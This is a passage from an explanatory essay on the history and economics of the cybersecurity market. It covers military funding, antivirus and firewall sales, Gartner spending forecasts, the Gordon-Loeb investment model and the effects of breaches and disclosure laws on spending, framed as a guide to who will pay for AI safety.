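# How cybersecurity became a market, and what that suggests about who will pay for AI safety

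## The security industry and what it sells

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from theft, damage and unauthorised use. It began as a concern of the American military in the 1960s and is now an industry with sales of about $250 billion a year. Companies, governments and households buy software that blocks malicious programs and equipment that filters network traffic, and hire specialists to watch for intruders or test defences. Other security work has few or no buyers. Governments, charities and volunteers do much of it, including maintaining public lists of known software flaws and the free code that commercial products contain.

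That split raises the general question of which protective work finds customers. An answer would help predict who will pay for AI safety. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, including systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users. It differs from AI security, which means protecting AI systems and the organisations that use them from attack, data leaks and misuse. The market research firm Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend about $2.8 billion on AI security this year.

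### Research that the military paid for

Early computers ran users' programs one at a time. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s served many users at once and held several users' programs and data in memory together, so one user could in principle read or overwrite another's work. This worried the armed forces, though universities mostly did not mind. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the field of computer security to this military concern.

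In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that designers had to assume that users' programs were hostile. He guessed that a properly designed control program would probably cost no more than 10 percent extra. A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation set out the problem at length in 1970. Two years later a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the US Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not trust any computer to keep classified material from users without clearance. "Tiger teams", which tried to break into systems on the owner's behalf, had succeeded every time. The panel found that the computer industry was doing almost nothing that would help, and it proposed an $8 million research programme.

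Much of the government money that followed went into the "security kernel", a small piece of software that checks every request for data against a list of permissions. The hope was that mathematicians could prove that the design of a small enough kernel contained no way round the rules. In the 1980s the Defense Department published the Orange Book, named after the colour of its cover, which set criteria for grading the security of computer systems. The grades ran from D, for little or no protection, up to A1, which required a formal proof that the system's specification matched a mathematical model of security.

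Businesses were meanwhile buying simpler products called access control programs, which limited the files each employee could open. *The Origin and Early History of the Computer Security Software Products Industry* (Yost, 2015) dates the start of the security software trade to the second half of the 1970s, when IBM and a start-up called SKK began selling these programs for mainframes, the large central computers of the period. Using oral histories and archival records, Yost found in *Access Control Software, Corporate Responsibility, and the Origin and Early History* that even in this market, many customers moved towards serious security only as a last resort.

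The high-grade systems did much worse. Honeywell built the first one to reach A1 and sold fewer than 30 copies, too few to cover the cost. When the company set out to rework it for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the top grade would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over the grade below, and Honeywell gave up on formal proof. Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel passed a field test with outside users, but Digital cancelled it. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, explained that the market was too small to repay the work.

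MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building and evaluating a highly secure system took years, so it was expensive and out of date by the time it reached the market. Government buyers who had asked for strong security in their tenders then waived the requirement and bought something cheaper and newer. Low sales pushed the price up further, and US export controls cut off many foreign customers. Banks, the obvious civilian market, cared more about unauthorised changes to their records than about leaks, and the modest protections of grade C suited them well enough.

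Some of Digital's own staff thought enough potential users wanted strong security, but the company had timed its product badly. Its time-sharing system was nearly ready just as customers were moving to individual workstations. The company had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of wiring office computers together. Still, the Pentagon's own purchasing officers often would not pay the extra price of secure products, even though the Pentagon had paid for the research, written the standard and evaluated the products.

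### Antivirus firms and the Morris worm

The industry's next product, antivirus software, did not need a military sponsor. Personal computers spread through homes and offices in the 1980s, and viruses (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another) spread with them, often on floppy disks. The German company G Data, founded in 1985, released an antivirus program later in the decade, and John McAfee started his company in California in 1987. Symantec, later one of the largest sellers, began in 1982 as a developer of artificial intelligence software and bought the utilities maker Peter Norton Computing in 1990, according to *Computer Security, Part 2*. Antivirus software was easy to explain to customers because it protected their own computers from viruses that could wreck their files.

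On 2 November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began spreading across the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities, laboratories and government agencies. A worm is a program that spreads over a network without any help from users. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, estimated that it infected up to 6,000 machines. The worm exploited weak passwords and two flaws in widely used system software. It destroyed no data, but it copied itself so many times that machines slowed to a halt, and the GAO thought that a few changes to the code could have made it far more damaging.

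University computer experts did most of the cleanup, and most sites were clear after two days. But they had no one to coordinate them. Each site looked after its own computers, each network had its own sponsor, and nobody was responsible for the Internet as a whole, so information about how to stop the worm spread poorly. GAO also found that software makers were sometimes slow to fix known flaws, and that sites sometimes failed to install the fixes they had.

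The government provided a remedy on 13 December 1988, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (1988), announced a Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a prototype for similar teams elsewhere. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) records that several more teams soon offered help around the clock. So by 1990 customers were paying to protect their own machines, while the government was paying for a service that every site on the network could use, whether or not it had contributed. That difference matters throughout the later history, because a firm's weak security can cost other people more than it costs the firm.

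### Firewalls, managed services and the cloud

Companies began connecting their internal networks to the Internet in the early 1990s, which created a market for firewalls, which filter the traffic between the two. Digital, which had recently given up on its security kernel, was among the first sellers. Check Point, an Israeli company started in 1993, built a large business on firewalls. They were practical because a company could put one at the edge of its network without changing the computers behind it, though they came with no mathematical proof of security.

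Around 2000, specialist firms began selling managed services, in which their staff monitor the customer's systems. After Amazon started renting out computing power in 2006, companies moved data onto rented machines and often set the access rules wrongly. In the 2010s, they began buying cloud security tools that find such mistakes.

### The main products and their buyers

Antivirus software now usually comes as part of "endpoint protection", which covers laptops, phones and servers. It compares files with known malicious programs and also looks for suspicious behaviour, such as a program encrypting every document on a disk. Gartner forecasts that businesses will spend about $21.3 billion on it in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade*. All consumer security software comes to $9 billion, under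 4 percent of total security spending.

Firewall equipment accounts for another $19.7 billion. Businesses and public bodies of nearly every size own firewalls and replace them as they age or as requirements change. In September 2026 Gartner raised its forecast of firewall growth for 2027 from 7.8 to 13.4 percent, because many installed models cannot run the new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Gartner expects government, finance and defence customers to replace theirs first, and Software Strategies Blog points out that these are the sectors with procurement mandates. Gartner left its forecasts for the other 40 product categories unchanged, apart from exchange-rate adjustments.

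Identity management grew out of the mainframe programs of the 1970s. It checks who a user is, through a password, a code on a phone or a fingerprint, and then controls what that user may open or change. Increasingly the user is a piece of software, such as an AI agent acting for an employee. Any organisation with more than a handful of staff needs identity management, if only to shut out people who have left. Gartner expects spending on it to be $25.5 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI*.

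Monitoring is meant to catch the attacks that get past other defences. Software collects records from across a network (log-ins, file transfers, new programs starting up) and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An analyst then decides whether the cause is an intruder or an employee working late. Large banks and government departments often run their own monitoring centres. Smaller organisations, which cannot staff one overnight, tend to hire an outside firm. One type of outside service, managed detection and response, should bring in $12.6 billion in 2027.

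In a penetration test, the customer pays specialists to attack its systems and report how they got in. This is a commercial version of the tiger teams of the early 1970s, and it has the same weakness that Air Force researchers saw then. If the testers fail to get in, the system may be secure, or the testers may not have been skilled enough. An auditor instead compares an organisation's practices with a written list of requirements, such as encrypting customer data and removing old accounts, and reports where it falls short. The organisation usually pays for the audit, but its customers or a regulator may be more interested in the result. Consultancies sell both services along with many others, and Gartner forecasts that the market for security consulting as a whole will be $31.7 billion in 2027.

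### How much customers spend

Gartner divides the market into software, services and network security. It publishes a new forecast every few months. No single public edition covers every recent year, so the table combines three editions.

| Billions of US dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | 76.6 | 95.0 | 105.9 | 126.9 |
| Security services | 65.6 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 93.5 |
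| Network security | 20.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Total | 162.1 | 193.4 | 213.0 | 247.5 |
| Edition of the forecast | August 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 | September 2026 |

The 2023 column comes from Gartner (2024) and the next two from Gartner (2025). The last comes from the September 2026 edition, as reported by Software Strategies Blog. North America accounts for 52 percent of the 2026 total and Europe for about 26 percent.

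Gartner's September 2026 forecast has security spending rising 28 percent in two years, from $192.9 billion in 2024 to $217.7 billion in 2025 and $247.5 billion in 2026. The table shows somewhat faster growth, more than half in three years, partly because it compares figures from different editions of the forecast and Gartner revised its estimates between them. In August 2024 it put that year's spending at $183.9 billion, but by July 2025 it had raised the figure to $193.4 billion, with most of the increase in software.

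These are also estimates from one firm, Gartner. *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2026 total at $244 billion, and the notice beneath its summary describes Gartner's publications as opinions, not statements of fact. Later revisions make little difference here. They raised the number to $248.2 billion and then lowered it to $247.5 billion, the second time entirely because of exchange rates.

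More importantly, the total covers only "end-user spending", which means what organisations and consumers pay to suppliers. In a forecast for Australia, Gartner (2026) defines services as consulting, professional and managed services. The wages of a company's own security staff do not fit any of the three segments, although they may be a considerable part of what a large bank spends on security. The total also leaves out work that nobody sells, such as a university cryptographer's research under a government grant, or a volunteer's repair of a flaw in free software, even if many companies run that software.

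## Why firms pay for their own protection and underpay for everyone else's

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives were at least as much to blame for weak security as technical flaws. Many security specialists used to treat it as a technical problem that better encryption, firewalls and proofs would solve. Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who could protect a system were not the ones who suffered when it failed.

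His best example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a firm facing the loss will choose its protection more carefully, though it won't necessarily spend more.

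Anderson gave a similar explanation for insecure software. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so the first company to win a large following can often keep it. This rewards companies for shipping early and fixing flaws later. Companies also need outside developers to write applications for their systems, and strict security makes that work harder. The Orange Book's top-grade systems were badly suited to that kind of competition.

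Economists had already named most of these problems. Anderson's paper helped start a research field that applied economists' ideas to security, and his later memoir, *Security Economics*, dates the field's first workshop to June 2002. Three of those ideas matter most for predicting who will pay.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on people outside the firm. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machine, but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. He proposed making network operators pay for the floods that came from their networks. The operators could then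 press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

Weak security at one firm can also put its business partners at risk, because an intruder in its network may find a way into theirs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) credits Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal with showing in 2003 that firms in this position invest too little when each decides alone. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concluded that underinvestment could be rational for a private firm.

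But some protection harms other people. If a bank strengthens its defences, a criminal may attack a different bank. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who picks the most rewarding target, and finds that each defender's spending pushes attacks towards the others. Firms may then spend more on their own defences than is best for society. So an externality does not by itself show that firms underspend, because that depends on whether the protection stops attacks or only moves them.

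### Benefits that nobody can keep to themselves

A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. CERT's warnings are an example. One university could act on a warning and others could still use it, and once a warning was public, CERT could not limit it to sites that had helped pay for it. Each site therefore had a reason to let others pay.

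*Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) treats cybersecurity in general as a public good, which markets will undersupply. That seems too broad, because an antivirus company can refuse updates to a customer who stops paying, and an analyst watching one company's network is not watching another's. The description fits knowledge much better, such as lists of flaws, research results, and warnings about new attacks. *The Adversarial Discount* argues more narrowly that some attacks become visible only when defenders combine signals from many organisations, and that no single firm can produce that combined picture by spending more on itself. The paper argues this by analogy, not from a formal model of several organisations.

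### Products that buyers cannot judge

In a market for lemons, buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so sellers cannot charge more for good ones. The name comes from a 1970 article about used cars by the economist George Akerlof. In Anderson's version, sellers have 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting either, so they offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers realize that only bad cars are for sale, and the price drops to $1,000.

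Security products have a similar problem because a firm that suffers no breach may have bought good protection or may have been lucky. How much outside evaluation helps depends on who pays the evaluator. The US government evaluated products under the Orange Book because it meant to rely on them itself. Under a later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid the laboratory, and so had a reason to look for a lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none of them satisfactory, though disputed cases are the ones most likely to look bad.

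Large buyers generally feel better informed. For *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers. Of these, 85 percent felt they had enough information to choose between products. They read analysts' rankings, asked their counterparts at other firms, and often ran competing products on their own networks before choosing.

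This is evidence against a simple lemons story, but confident buyers can still be wrong. In the same interviews, 46 percent thought their own organisation was spending about the right amount on security, but only 7 percent thought their peers were. IBM, which sponsored the study and sells security products, found most of the interviewees, and most of them worked for large organisations. Small firms have fewer ways to test what they buy. The people who approve security spending don't always understand it, either. *Inexpert Supervision*, a study of company boards, reports that directors without expertise often ask superficial questions and rely on the security chief to explain even how to oversee security.

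### How much a firm should spend on itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the best level of spending for a firm that counts only its own losses. Suppose a breach would cost the firm L dollars and has probability v if the firm spends nothing more on security. The firm's expected loss is then vL. (Gordon and Loeb separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds. Here the attack is certain, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

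If the firm spends z dollars, the probability of a breach falls to S(z,v), and the expected loss falls by [v − S(z,v)]L. Subtracting the cost of the security gives the net benefit:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

The firm chooses the z that maximizes this. It should keep spending as long as one more dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb assume that spending always reduces risk, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that enough spending can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes but never eliminate it. They also assume that protection works from the first dollar and that the firm cares only about average outcomes. They try two families of formulas for S. One is v/(az+1)^b, where a and b measure how well the spending works and b is at least 1, and the other is v^(az+1). In both, the best z is at most vL/e, where e is about 2.718. That is about 37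 percent of the expected loss, so a firm that expects to lose $1 million should spend at most about $370,000.

Under the second formula, if a is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe. It should also spend nothing when v is above about 0.7, because the information is too expensive to protect.

### Where the 37 percent limit comes from, and where it fails

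The limit holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. If h is the fraction that the last worthwhile dollar removes, earlier dollars each removed at least that fraction. After spending z, the original risk v has therefore fallen to a remaining risk S of at most v·e^(−hz), so z is at most (1/h)·ln(v/S). At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If a breach would lose the firm L, this means hSL = 1, or 1/h = SL. Substituting SL for 1/h shows that z is at most vL·x·ln(1/x), where x = S/v is the share of the original risk that remains. Since x·ln(1/x) is never larger than 1/e, the firm should spend at most 1/e of its original expected loss, vL.

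Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to every formula that met their conditions. Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He used the formula S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which a fixed budget b removes the risk completely. Each dollar cuts the risk by less than the one before, but by a growing fraction of the risk that remains. If k is just above 2 and a firm could remove an expected loss of $2 million by spending $2 million, it does best by spending almost $1 million, or nearly 50 percent of the expected loss. Willemson then adjusted the formula to meet all the original conditions, and the best level of spending could still come as close to 50 percent as he liked.

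Willemson pushed the 37 percent figure close to 100 percent by dropping one technical condition, that the curve's second derivative be continuous. At that extreme, a firm spends nearly as much on protection as it expected to lose, so it gains almost nothing. Willemson also saw no reason to think that any of Gordon and Loeb's formulas described a real system. The 37 percent figure is therefore a useful rule of thumb for protection with quickly diminishing returns, but it doesn't hold for all security spending.

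Other limits of the model matter more for who pays. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a decision-maker facing ruin would not care only about the average loss. They did not model attackers who change targets, or losses to anyone but the firm. They also noted that a large enough initial cost could make any security spending uneconomic. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops a different simplification and lets attacks arrive in bursts.

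### A worked example with losses to others

The simplest of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, S = v/(az+1), shows how much an externality can matter. Let v be 0.5 and a be 0.00001 per dollar, so that spending $100,000 cuts the chance of a breach from 50 to 25 percent. Suppose a breach would cost the firm $4 million and other people, such as customers whose records are stolen, another $6 million.

Left to itself, the firm counts only its own $4 million loss. Its expected loss starts at 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million. An extra dollar of security reduces that by avL/(az+1)² dollars, which is $20 when z is zero. The firm stops spending when the saving falls to $1, which happens when (az+1)² = avL = 20. So az+1 is about 4.47, az is about 3.47, and dividing by 0.00001 gives spending of about $347,000. The chance of a breach is then about 11 percent.

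At that point another dollar would save the firm only $1 but save other people $1.50, so someone counting everyone's losses would spend more. With L at $10 million, avL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the best amount to spend is about $607,000.

Now suppose a law makes the firm compensate its customers for $2 million of their losses. The total harm from a breach is still $10 million, but the firm now bears $6 million of it. With avL at 30, the firm spends about $448,000.

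| Losses the firm counts | Best spending | Chance of a breach | Everyone's expected loss plus the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own $4 million | $347,000 | 11.2% | $1.47 million |
| $6 million, after the law | $448,000 | 9.1% | $1.36 million |
| All $10 million | $607,000 | 7.1% | $1.31 million |

By moving a third of the outside loss onto the firm, the law closes about 39 percent of the gap in spending. It removes a larger share of the avoidable waste in total cost, about 69 percent, because the first extra dollars prevent the most harm. The exact figures depend on the formula and on the made-up value of a, but the law narrows the gap and reduces waste either way, as long as the firm's spending reduces the harm to others instead of moving attacks elsewhere.

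### Four purchase tests

The theory suggests four purchase tests for any piece of security work. Does the buyer bear the loss the work would prevent? Does the benefit stay with the buyer? Does a rule or contract require the purchase? Can the buyer judge the work's quality?

A firm that bears the loss has a reason to buy protection and to care whether it works. Tools that protect the buyer's own money, files and operations should therefore sell well, while tools that stop the buyer's computers from harming strangers should sell poorly. The size of the loss matters too. With the formula and the value of *a* in the worked example, a firm whose own expected loss was below $100,000 would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

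A firm that stands to lose money from a security flaw may still not pay to fix it if it can wait for somebody else to pay. A flaw in popular free software might hurt every firm that runs it, but each firm can use the repaired version no matter who paid for the repair. Sellers do best when they can withhold the product from people who have not paid, as they can with a software licence or an analyst's time. Work that everyone can use will usually need funding from a government, a donor or a group of firms that agree to share the cost. A very large user may still pay alone if it would gain more than the whole cost.

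Rules and contracts can get firms to buy protection when their own incentives are too weak. In the worked example, a regulator could require the firm to spend $607,000. Obeying would leave the firm about $96,000 worse off than its preferred choice, so it would obey if it expected to lose more than that by refusing. But a firm that buys only because of a rule will look for the cheapest product that satisfies it. Rules also do little when nobody enforces them, as with the Pentagon's waived tender requirements.

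Buyers who cannot judge quality may still buy, but they will choose by price, a familiar brand or a certificate. Careful sellers then struggle to charge for work that the customer cannot see. But a product can sell badly even when buyers can judge its quality, as Honeywell's A1 system did despite its top grade.

The tests therefore predict the direction of demand but not its size. Antivirus software does well on the questions about loss and benefit, while CERT's public warnings fail the question about whether whoever pays for them keeps the benefit.

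### How managers actually set budgets

The main objection to all this is that security managers rarely do the calculation. Only a few of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed used a numerical return on investment to set priorities. One in healthcare called the idea a fallacy, because security was just a cost of doing business. Most relied on industry best practice or on frameworks, which are structured lists of risks and controls. One security chief's team, however, often passed over the ten biggest risks in its framework to work on the eleventh, which it thought was the most important.

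Other researchers have found much the same. Weishäupl, Yasasin and Schryen (2018), in *Information Security Investments*, studied several firms and found that outside pressures largely drove their spending. The firms had no standard way of deciding and hardly ever measured the results. *To calculate or to follow others* (Shao, Siponen and Pahnila, 2019) surveyed 106 organisations in Finland and found that mandatory requirements and copying other organisations were both significant motives. A Finnish doctoral thesis, *Understanding information systems (IS) security investments in organizations*, goes further and argues that managers cannot maximise the benefit of security spending because nobody can reliably calculate its costs and benefits. Gordon and Loeb admitted that there was no simple way to find the probabilities their model requires.

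Purchasing records are harder to interpret. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that reported no attack. In the group that reported no attack, the average number of security products rose from about 2.5 in 2018 to 5.1 in 2022. These organisations may have been copying their peers, or responding to a real increase in danger or to new rules. The attacked organisations moved towards large, well-known vendors. That fits Anderson's remark that managers buy from such vendors, even when they know the product is second-rate, because they are less likely to be fired if it fails.

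This evidence rules out using the Gordon-Loeb formula to forecast what a particular firm will spend. It weakens the purchase tests less, because they do not require anyone to solve an equation. A manager who buys to satisfy an auditor is responding to a rule, and one who copies a respected competitor may do so because quality is hard to judge. When Moore and colleagues asked executives to rank what drove their spending, the most common answers were compliance and the belief that a purchase would reduce the firm's own risk.

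The simple model leaves out the effects of copying. If managers are protecting their reputations as well as their networks, a good new product may sell slowly until a few respected firms have bought it, and a mediocre one may keep selling because everybody else has it.

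## How attacks and disclosure laws changed spending

Firms learn from attacks what a breach can cost. Breach-disclosure laws, which require organisations to tell affected people or authorities when data is exposed, can make the next breach cost more. In theory, both should increase spending on security. The evidence on attacks is fairly direct, because researchers can see which products firms install and which jobs they advertise afterwards. Most studies of disclosure laws instead measure identity theft or the number of breaches, which don't show what firms spent.

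### What firms buy after an attack

Hajizada and colleagues matched each ransomware victim with an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry. They took the change in the victims' security products from 2018, before the attacks, to 2022 and subtracted the change in the matched group's. This method, called difference-in-differences, should remove the effects of changes that everyone faced, such as new threats or rules.

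The researchers cared more about the range of products than the number, since a firm may own several firewalls but no backup system. They used a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that divides security into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. Their database also sorts products into 12 categories, and they treat firewalls, identity management, endpoint protection and monitoring as the core.

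| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Extra increase in the attacked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |

All three extra increases are statistically significant. The attacked organisations also finished with more products in total, an average of 6.5 against 5.1, but the difference in how much the totals grew could be due to chance.

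Attacks explain only part of the buying. Organisations that were attacked added 2.44 categories on average, and those that reported no attack added 1.58, so about two-thirds of the attacked organisations' increase would probably have happened anyway. Some of the increase in both groups may only reflect changes in the database, which covered more products in 2022 and classified them differently. That doesn't affect the comparison as long as it inflated both groups equally. The contrast is clearest in the core categories, where organisations that reported no attack covered no more in 2022 than in 2018.

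The attacked group's move towards large vendors looks less dramatic in the raw numbers. In 2018 its members had an average of 0.76 products from "platform" vendors, which sell in at least two categories, compared with 1.04 in the other group. By 2022 both groups averaged about 7.3. Both were moving towards platform vendors, and the attacked organisations were partly catching up. The data don't include prices, so they can't show how much more anyone spent.

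Costlier attacks seem more likely to prompt organisations to spend more on security. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asked organisations what their most disruptive breach had cost and what they had done about it. In the surveys for 2018 to 2020, those reporting higher costs were more likely to say they had increased security spending. The link was stronger when an outsider, such as a customer or the police, had noticed the breach first, perhaps because managers took that as a sign that their own monitoring had failed. The surveys recorded whether spending rose, but not by how much.

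Firms also respond to breaches by advertising for security staff, lawyers and public relations staff. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, combines a list of reported breaches with about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020. After a breach, a firm was about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month, and about two points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. Breaches of paper records had no such effect on security hiring, which makes it more likely that the digital breaches caused the increase. Firms whose breaches attracted a lot of news coverage and web searches put more emphasis on hiring security staff.

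The published version of the study estimates that the average breached firm spent about $62,000 a year in wages on extra hiring for security, legal and public relations jobs combined. Public relations hiring often came first. This is a small change, because many of these organisations were large and they posted about 130 job advertisements a month on average. The true response may be bigger, because job advertisements don't show work that firms contract out.

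### California's law and its successors

In September 2002 California passed Senate Bill 1386, the first general breach-disclosure law in the United States, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It covered any company that did business in the state and held computerised personal information about its residents, wherever the company was based. If an intruder had probably obtained a resident's name together with, say, a social security or driving licence number, the company had to tell that person promptly. Customers could sue a company that did not tell them. The law did not apply to encrypted data.

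California's disclosure law became famous in February 2005 because of ChoicePoint, a Georgia company that sold personal records to insurers, employers and other businesses. Criminals had posed as legitimate customers and bought records on about 145,000 people across the country. ChoicePoint first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, the only victims with a legal right to a letter, and contacted the others after a public outcry. In January 2006 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and $5 million for victims. It also had to run a security programme and have an outside specialist audit it every two years until 2026. Better checks on new customers might have stopped the thieves, but a better firewall would not have, because they had not needed to break into ChoicePoint's computers.

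Other states soon copied California. Eight laws took effect in 2005 and 19 more in 2006, according to a later draft of Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*. All 50 states had such a law by 2018. Some states require a company to notify people whenever an outsider has probably obtained their data, while others let it stay silent if it judges that harm is unlikely. Some states also require a report to the attorney general or to the credit reporting agencies. Early limits on civil penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida, and many states set no limit.

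Newer rules also require reports to regulators, investors or security agencies. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to a regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, they also had to tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and no longer requiring reports of less serious breaches.

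In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for listed companies. It gave them four business days to tell investors about an incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A year earlier, Congress had passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which calls for operators of essential services to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, describes the act as mainly a national security law.

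That duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and then aimed for May 2026. These reports go to the government, not to customers, so they put less pressure on a firm's reputation than a letter to every victim does.

### What disclosure costs a firm

A disclosure law can make breaches more expensive for a firm, as the compensation law did in the earlier worked example, even though it does not require the firm to buy any security.

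Notification is the most predictable cost of a breach. A firm has to send letters and answer calls, and it often pays for victims' credit monitoring. IBM estimated that notification cost an average of $370,000 in 2023 and that a breach cost an average of $4.88 million worldwide in 2024, so notification is probably a small part of the total. The larger figure calls for some caution because IBM sells security products.

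Lost customers could cost far more, and supporters of the laws hoped the threat of losing them would make firms more careful. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this on the American retailer Home Depot. In September 2014 the public learned that criminals had been stealing card details from its tills for months, taking about 56 million card numbers. The researchers obtained debit card sales from one large bank for 302 stores over 20 weeks around the news. They reasoned that angry customers could switch most easily if a competitor was nearby, so they compared the 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with the 114 that did not.

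They found no sign that stores near a Lowe's lost business, but their sales estimate is imprecise enough that a fall of around 16 percent would still fit the data. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. The design would also miss customers who left both kinds of store equally, or who kept shopping but paid in cash. Still, if the largest retail card breach up to that time had driven away a great many customers, some of the loss should have shown up in the visits.

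The Home Depot breach is also evidence against the idea that firms learn from each other's disclosures. Criminals had used an earlier version of the same malicious program against the retailer Target in 2013. Target's breach was national news, but Home Depot still did not protect its tills in time.

Customers elsewhere have reacted, but not for long. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) found that after a breach at a large Indian food delivery company, digital payments fell by about 9 percent relative to cash and then recovered. The thieves had taken names, email addresses and passwords but no payment details, so some customers may have paid in cash to avoid a risk that doing so did not reduce. In a survey that Bana and colleagues cite, only 11 percent of people said they had stopped dealing with a firm after a breach.

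Investors do not punish most firms much either. Bana and colleagues cite a research review which found that a breach typically lowers a listed company's share value by 0.3 percent, and that the loss is usually brief. A few catastrophic breaches did far more damage. Some companies also seem to announce breaches on busy news days, when fewer people will notice.

Lawsuits have been a weak threat because victims often struggle to prove harm. Someone whose card number was stolen may lose nothing, or may be defrauded years later and be unable to trace the fraud to the breach. In *Breached and Denied*, Pang and Vance (2025) note that researchers know little about the material harm to individuals, and look for it in refused mortgage applications. California has made suing easier by setting damages of at least $100 per record in some cases, according to Kesari. A breach of 100,000 records could cost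 a firm $10 million even if no customer could prove a financial loss, though insurance may cover part of it.

The threat of a lawsuit can also steer money towards lawyers. After a hacker took data on more than 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank hired a law firm to manage its response, and the law firm hired the technical and public relations specialists. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) explains that this arrangement can let a company keep the specialists' findings confidential under the rules protecting legal advice. Other firms may then never learn from the investigation.

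Regulators can demand more than most individual victims can. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle a case that state attorneys general brought over a data breach. Regulators can bring such a case even when a firm's customers are indifferent or can't prove their losses. But Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) point out in an early draft of their study that heavy penalties may discourage firms from looking for breaches. A firm that fears disclosure enough may avoid buying detection tools, since it can't report a breach it doesn't know about.

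Disclosure can also help without costing the firm much. People who are told of a breach can cancel a card, watch their accounts or freeze their credit reports, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in their names. These steps could reduce identity theft even if no firm improved its security. Kesari cites estimates that 9 to 30 percent of victims sign up for protection when a firm offers it.

### Whether identity theft fell

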